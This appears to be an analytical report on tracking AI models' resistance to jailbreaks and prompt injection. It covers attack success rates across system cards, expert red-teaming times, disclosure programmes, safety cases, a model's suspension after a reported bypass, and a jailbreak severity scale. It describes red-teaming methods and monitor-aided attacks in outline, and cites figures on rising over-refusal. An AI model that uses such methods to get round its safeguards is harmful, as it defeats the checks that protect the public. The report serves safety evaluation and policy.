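The ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks that Davies described in his talk both came from tests of biological misuse. In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute adds that its expert had to develop a new attack for the second model, and that the two attacks worked about equally well once found. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours.

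Each of these times is a single observation, so chance could explain some of the difference. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. Two equally resistant systems would then produce times that differ by a factor of at least 40 in 2/(1 + 40) of cases, or about 5%. A 40-fold difference is therefore about the smallest that one test per system can establish at the usual 5% error level, and a difference between six hours and seven could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a real improvement is stronger than this calculation suggests, because a known attack broke one system and the other required a new one.

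The same report shows that the trend depends heavily on the model and the type of request tested. Experts needed very different amounts of time to jailbreak two recent models from different developers for biological misuse. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological requests took much longer to find than one for other harmful requests, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. The institute attributes these differences mainly to uneven investment, though models may also be easier to defend on harmful subjects with few innocent uses. Even the best-defended systems in the report were vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

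OpenAI's system cards extend the record into 2026, though for cybersecurity instead of biology.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic ones. For GPT-5.6, the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again, in repeated rounds. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

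These figures show that skilled people with good access could still break a leading developer's cyber safeguards in about a working day. They do not show that resistance has stopped improving since 2025, because the subject changed and the institute's testers had help that a real attacker would lack. On GPT-5.6, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw its verdicts immediately.

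On FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that held up. The difference in method probably explains this. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research that combined simple public techniques. This is apparently the work behind the leaderboard, as Gleave runs FAR.AI. A system can resist those combinations and still fall to experts who develop new attacks with inside information.

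OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock forbidden help and preserve the model's ability to use it. OpenAI doesn't say how many expert hours these tests took, so the result can't extend the series. Computing time can't replace expert hours here because the figures for the two models aren't comparable. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 on one part of the search for Astra, but the Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, which had also become more efficient.

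### Prompt injection across successive system cards

Developers publish prompt injection rates more regularly than expert hours. The table gives these rates for Anthropic's Claude models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), VentureBeat, and Digital Applied's company blog (2026).

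| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Agent operating a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Agent operating a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 2.09% |
| | Gray Swan, later benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
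| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, later benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Picking one rate per model from this table could make resistance appear to improve or worsen. The fall from 63% to 2.0% compares a rate that allows 100 attempts with one that allows 15. The benchmark apparently changed as well, from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming test, which Anthropic used earlier, to its test of indirect prompt injection. On coding tasks, the rate seems to rise from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the newer model was less resistant or Anthropic used stronger attacks or different tasks.

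The most reliable comparisons are between two models in the same test with the same number of attempts. The two available, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the later Gray Swan benchmark and Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on coding, both show a clear improvement. But the improvement has not been steady. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding. If Fable 5's coding result is typical of both versions, Mythos Preview was harder to hijack than Mythos 5.

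Opus 5 also resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

OpenAI runs several generations of models on the same tests, which makes them easier to compare. In a test of instructions planted in connected services, the attack success rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.5. In a harder test involving search and function calls, it fell from 57.7% for GPT-5.1 to 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table in OpenAI's card doesn't state how many attempts were allowed in either test. Two months later, OpenAI retired both tests because recent models scored too well for them to be useful.

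Astra's card replaced the earlier tests with two others, and the apparent progress depends heavily on which test is used. The GPT-Red row assumes that OpenAI's starting figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | Not stated | 0% | Retired |
| Search and function calls | Not stated | 9.0% | Retired |
| GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 3.8% | 0.2% |
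| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra is about 18 times better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test and about three times better on Gray Swan's. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, which may explain some of the gap between the two results, so Gray Swan's is the more cautious estimate of progress. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 selected attacks from contests held up to April 2026, so it doesn't measure how well Astra resists attacks designed specifically for it. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with the 2.0% for Opus 5 is fair only if both companies used the same edition of the benchmark and comparable safeguards.

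### From a report to a fix

Testing over time is useful partly because developers act on the results. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the AI Security Institute uses its findings to help companies strengthen their safeguards. Developers also learn of attacks from bounty programmes, outside researchers, their own red teams and reviews of customer traffic. They reproduce the attack, adjust or retrain the safeguards, and run the attack again. They should also add the attack to their fixed test suite, so that a later update doesn't undo the repair unnoticed.

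OpenAI published figures for one such repair, to a universal jailbreak that an automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after further changes. That result covers only this attack, and the institute kept finding others that worked against the same product.

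A developer usually has only a few examples of a new attack, and blocking those exact prompts would achieve little. In rapid response, the developer generates many variants of the examples and trains a filter on them, hoping to block the rest of the family. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining also supports the idea that a filter can keep up with gradual changes. OpenAI's tests on Astra fit this pattern. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a working exploit on its benchmark. However, Astra was a new model with new training, so the filters may not fully explain the result. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and had to add further defences.

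Retraining after every report can also make a system refuse too much. SecureBio, which tests biological safeguards, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means Astra turned away nearly five times as many of them.

### Bounties and disclosure

Attacks that nobody reports stay unfixed, and researchers outside the companies often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific programme for jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted to take part. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless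 it consents. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher whose attack works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which have no field for describing a method, and it doesn't promise a response. SpaceXAI offers an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

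Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly right, since patching one attack leaves the underlying weakness in place. But a quick patch can still stop people from copying a published attack while the longer work continues, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring reports. Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid written reports, since a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

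Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the severity of attacks on their own products, often by unpublished rules. A developer has an interest in a low grade, though that grade may be correct. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Readers can't settle such a dispute without inspecting the evidence, so an independent grader would help honest developers as well as researchers.

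Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already meets several of these objections. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend this approach to other harms, with payment and a published grading scheme. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field that would benefit from such a system, but the clearinghouse would also fill a gap in the public record by publishing how many jailbreaks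 each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

A jailbreak fix is often harder to verify than a software patch, because a developer who retrains a filter can show only that it blocks the variants somebody tried. A clearinghouse would therefore need to define "fixed" by a test, such as a maximum success rate on new variants, and repeat the test after later updates.

### What breaks a series

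A change of judge can be mistaken for a change in the model. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 and Astra cards that its policies, graders and data sets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards unless the scores appear in the same table. A change of judge is one of the easier changes to correct for. A tester who has kept the old responses can rescore them with the new judge, and the difference between the two sets of scores shows how much the change of judge contributed.

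A change of testers is harder to correct for, and even the same testers improve with practice. OpenAI notes that its outside red teams have learned its policies and safeguards by working on several launches. If a team takes six hours to break each of two successive models, the second may therefore be more resistant, because the team was more skilled by then. Testers could estimate this effect by having a new team attack both models, with half its members starting on each, but providers often retire hosted models before anyone can do so.

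Configuration faults can prevent testers from getting a result. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a fault in the version it gave the institute prevented testers from checking the final configuration. OpenAI reported that this configuration blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from its other outside tests, but that is weak evidence that it would block the institute's own attack. Faults can also produce plausible but wrong scores. Nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. Testers can catch some of these errors by including a reference model with a known score in every run.

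A series also breaks when the tester loses access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give the UK institute the model for testing before its release in September 2026. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of such tests. Similar US organisations did get access, but their results can't simply fill the gap because different testers produced them. Gaps are especially awkward when developers choose which models to submit, because they could hold back those they expect to do badly. Anyone who publishes the series should mark the missing model rather than connect the results on either side of it.

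## Why a tracked rate is preferred to a declaration of safety

Repeated testing is expensive, never finishes, and produces figures that are hard to compare. Customers and governments would find it easier to use a plain statement that a model is safe. The argument against making such a statement has five steps:

1. People keep inventing attacks, so nobody can list them all.
2. A red-team suite samples only attacks that somebody already knows.
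3. Its result therefore limits the risk only under its own threat model.
4. Systems and attackers both change after a model's release.
5. People who decide whether to release or use a model have to weigh its risks against its benefits, so they need quantities.

On this view, a dated attack success rate, published with its conditions and measured again later, is worth more than a declaration.

### How well the steps hold

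The claim that nobody can block every attack has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. Vassilev extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails and concludes that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The article's explanation is that finite rules cannot cover the infinite ways of phrasing a request, but a single rule that blocks every message would cover them all. Such a rule would make the model useless, so the impossibility can hold only for systems that still have to answer some requests.

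A proof that some bypass exists also doesn't show how hard it is to find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that every model is vulnerable in principle because training only approximates the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but that developers can make the remaining gaps very hard to exploit. Developers therefore can't guarantee safety while new attacks keep appearing, but they could still build a defence that almost nobody can beat.

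A test can cover new attacks as well as known ones if it includes attackers who invent them. Anthropic describes an automated test of this kind in its system card for Fable 5.1. An attacking model with no refusal training can call the guarded model up to 400 times. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A program checks whether the attacking model achieved its goal.

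Such a test can find methods that nobody had described, but only ones its attacker is able to find. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that, as CNAS explains, gets useful feedback from systems whose internals the attacker can't see. The January result was still an accurate record of what those testers had achieved, but it couldn't include a method published a month later.

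A test result mostly applies only to the threat model it was tested under. It carries over to weaker attackers with the same aims, who will probably fail where experts failed, but not to attackers with different aims. Before Fable 5's launch, testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This gave little indication of what would happen if someone asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is essentially how Anthropic describes the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market.

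The easiest step to confirm is that safeguards change after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and replaced its cyber classifier within a month. In August it announced that it had retrained the biology classifier. In September it also changed the rules, so that Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities and blocks such searches only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them.

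This last change makes attack success rates harder to compare over time, because finding vulnerabilities in code was part of what Amazon reported as a bypass in June. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic notes that its current policy permits both. An attack success rate can therefore fall because the developer now permits something, even if the model behaves as before, so testers have to record which version of the policy they used.

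The need for quantities is easiest to see from a rough formula:

expected added harm = serious attempts × success rate × added harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people a month seriously try to misuse a model and 0.5% of them succeed. If four of those five people could have got the same help from another tool, the model has enabled one extra case of misuse a month. A decision-maker can compare that one case with the good the model does, which is impossible with a bare statement that the model is or isn't safe. But the number of serious attempts and the harm from each success matter just as much as the success rate, and the evidence for both is usually much weaker.

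### What a rate leaves out

An average attack success rate can hide one catastrophic success. Two models that each fail on five goals in 1,000 have the same rate, even if one gives away five pieces of minor advice and the other gives away four and a working attack on a power grid. The June version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* made the related point that the weakness left in Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was larger than aggregate figures suggested. Reporting each attack family and category of harm separately helps, but it still counts every success equally. The remedy is to rate severity as well as frequency.

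A published rate can also become a target, as happened in software security with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies for years set repair deadlines largely by these scores, although research had found that prioritising by severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The government has since replaced that policy with one that also considers whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

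A developer under similar pressure could train on the public suite, choose a lenient judge, or block so many harmless requests that few attacks get through. Secret test attacks and published false positive rates make this harder. A certificate of safety would not remove the temptation, since a developer who only needs to pass has no reason to do better than the pass mark.

Another objection is that release is a yes-or-no decision, so somebody still has to turn the rate into a verdict. Release can happen in degrees. Anthropic sells one model with two levels of safeguards, and OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. But each of those steps still needs a threshold, which people have to choose, because measurement can't determine it. If they choose it before the test, the result can decide the question, whereas afterwards each side can argue for the number that suits it.

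Some narrow properties can be proved. If an email assistant has no permission to send messages, no prompt can make it send one, and declaring this is better than reporting a success rate. Resilient Cyber argues for such "hard boundaries" around agents. They don't help with a property like "never gives useful help to a criminal", which depends on what an answer means and what its reader already knows. A proof of a design also doesn't rule out faults in the implementation, such as the software fault in Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme that let through text the classifier had already flagged.

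### The safety case

The best compromise between reporting only a rate and simply declaring a system safe is a safety case, which engineers have long used for railways and nuclear plants. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with supporting evidence and a list of the assumptions it depends on. UK AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025, under the heading *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

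An invented case shows how one might work. A developer claims that its model will contribute to no more than about one serious cyberattack a month, on these grounds:

- Threat reports suggest that about 200 capable people a month will try to misuse it.
- Expert testers needed 40 hours to find a working jailbreak, and the developer estimates that 90% of attackers would give up before then.
- Monitoring stops 95% of those who find one before they can finish an attack.

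The estimate is then 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 attack a month.

If somebody posts a working jailbreak online, nobody has to spend 40 hours any more, so all 200 have a jailbreak and the estimate rises to 200 × 0.05 = 10 a month. The developer can write into the case that if a jailbreak becomes public, the claim lapses until the developer has blocked it. The case therefore gives a yes-or-no answer with a date and conditions, and it commits the developer to watching for events that would make that answer false.

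The figures in such a case can be very uncertain. The 90% is a guess about human patience, and multiplying the figures assumes that people who find jailbreaks are no better than others at evading monitoring, which is doubtful. The developer also writes the case and wants it to succeed. Still, a critic can challenge a particular assumption and recalculate, which is much harder to do with a statement that safeguards are strong.

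Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the outline of a safety case, described in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to find, that monitoring would catch those that worked, and that it would keep customer data for 30 days to investigate. It concluded that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market. The statement doesn't quantify "narrow" or "expensive", or specify a finding that would have made Anthropic withdraw the model.

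### What governments ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shape what Anthropic publishes about risk. To meet them, Anthropic keeps a compliance framework that documents how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks, and it engages outside evaluators. The framework ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model in the lower of two cyber tiers can help people carry out known kinds of attack, while a model in the upper tier can run whole operations and develop new kinds of attack by itself. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says the model is getting closer to the upper one.

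In the United States, the demands grew out of individual cases. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic recorded three commitments after the suspension of Fable 5: to look for and fix security risks, to collaborate on future releases and to tell the government about malicious activity. The White House was also speeding up work on a standard approval process, with major roles for the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

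Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks, and to share each new safeguard so that others can test it.

These demands are procedural. As described in these sources, none sets a maximum attack success rate or requires proof that a model resists every jailbreak. They fit the case for tracking quite well, but they leave open how bad a jailbreak has to be before a model comes off the market, which was the most important question in June 2026.

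### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about its plans several times without meeting an objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

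On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take it down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the directive as the first use of export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

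Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What the two sides could show

The public evidence for the government's concern is thin. The directive gave no details, and Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a "highly credible" partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said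 the White House had never raised the matter.

Officials had a reason for treating Fable 5 differently from its rivals. One told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos's capabilities, so a bypass that would be tolerable in a rival model could be dangerous in Fable 5.

Anthropic replied that the flaws exposed in the demonstration it saw were minor, simple and already known. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. It added that other models could also reproduce the report's one piece of exploit code, which its first statement had not mentioned.

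This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the same way of asking had worked on very difficult vulnerabilities, Fable 5 might have found some that no weaker model could. To rule that out, somebody would have to try the technique on hard targets and compare Fable 5's results with other models'. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

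Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the Amazon report justified. In her view, the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and the model had done what it was meant to do. Her opinion deserves weight because she had read the report, though Anthropic chose to share it with her. Other critics objected to the government's methods. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now be less open with the government. CNAS called the severity "contested" and attributed this to the lack of a standing process for judging it.

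Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. The UK institute has found jailbreaks in every system it tested, so this is probably true of a rule applied to all models. The argument is less convincing against a rule that covers only models with unusually dangerous abilities, which is closer to what the official described to Axios.

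A tracked record existed, but it played no visible part in the decision. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security company 0DIN had run its known jailbreaks on three successive models, and that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short, and attacks collected from older models tend to make newer ones look safer. Even so, the fall from 91 to 11 suggests that Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8, which people went back to using during the suspension.

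That record would not have settled the dispute, however. By the end of June, both sides accepted that the technique had got past the safeguards. They disagreed about how much harm it made possible, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

### What "over 99%" establishes

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It doesn't say how many trials it ran or describe the test prompts. If it ran 1,000 trials and eight got through, the true block rate could be between about 98.4% and 99.6%. Even if none got through, it would have needed at least about 300 trials to support a claim of 99%.

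The figure also covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to stop. If 1% of attempts still get through and each is independent, an attacker who can make 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the information the model gives in the few remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker, but it published no examples.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, so readers can't tell how much usefulness the company gave up or whether a cruder filter would have done as well.

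Some accounts overstate the support for the figure. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI independently verified it, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so if Anthropic's report is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the model was suspended.

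The 99% figure is useful as a record that one known vulnerability was nearly fixed by a certain date, but it does not prove that Fable 5 had become safe. It would be more useful if Anthropic repeated the test after each update and published the number of trials.

### Whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on June 12 and June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. However, according to CNAS, the model's system card reported that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Both accounts could be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but CNAS doesn't say how broad it was.

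Anthropic also disputes the jailbreak that a hacker claimed shortly after launch, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports.

In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This claim is narrower than the June statements. The card's example of critical severity is a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not qualify, so the September statement leaves open whether Fable 5 has a universal jailbreak.

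Outside tests of Fable 5.1 were reassuring but limited. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information through chat with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, no successes on 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

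### Scoring severity

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A score depends on four axes:

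| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Other tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
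| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the finding is CJS-0. The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. This helps account for catastrophic risks that an average can hide, but it relies on the assessor's judgement.

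Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common server software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw at that moment, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have greatly increased attackers' capabilities and scored high. Today the same jailbreak producing the same answer scores CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the answer adds nothing to attackers' capabilities.

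The CJS scale is a useful addition because an attack success rate would be the same in 2021 and now. The scale also explains what the parties were arguing about in June. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding involves no capability gain and rates CJS-0. If the technique would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the rating could be much higher.

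That makes the comparison with other tools the most important part of the assessment. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers got a working exploit by combining its output with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own. The severity of those findings on the CJS scale depends largely on whether that expectation is correct, so it ought to be tested.

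The moving baseline can also hide risk. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. Each can point to the other's model as a tool that attackers already have, so a jailbreak of either model appears to add little to what attackers can do. Neither company then has a severe finding to fix, even though the total risk has risen. An assessor could avoid this by also recording what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, regardless of what other tools are available.

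Resilient Cyber raises a different problem. Like CVSS, the scale rates a technique without considering where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more for an agent with access to a company's live systems than for a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter predicts that organisations will have to adjust for this themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

The writer also doubts that companies should own a scale that grades their own products, and would prefer that an independent body take over the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, but this does not remove the AI companies' conflict of interest.

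CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Fable 5 returned. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task is far more useful for a real attack. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, so that the comparison with existing tools would not depend on the developer.

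Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. Its September system card describes the same four axes, and Anthropic itself still applied them to its own models.
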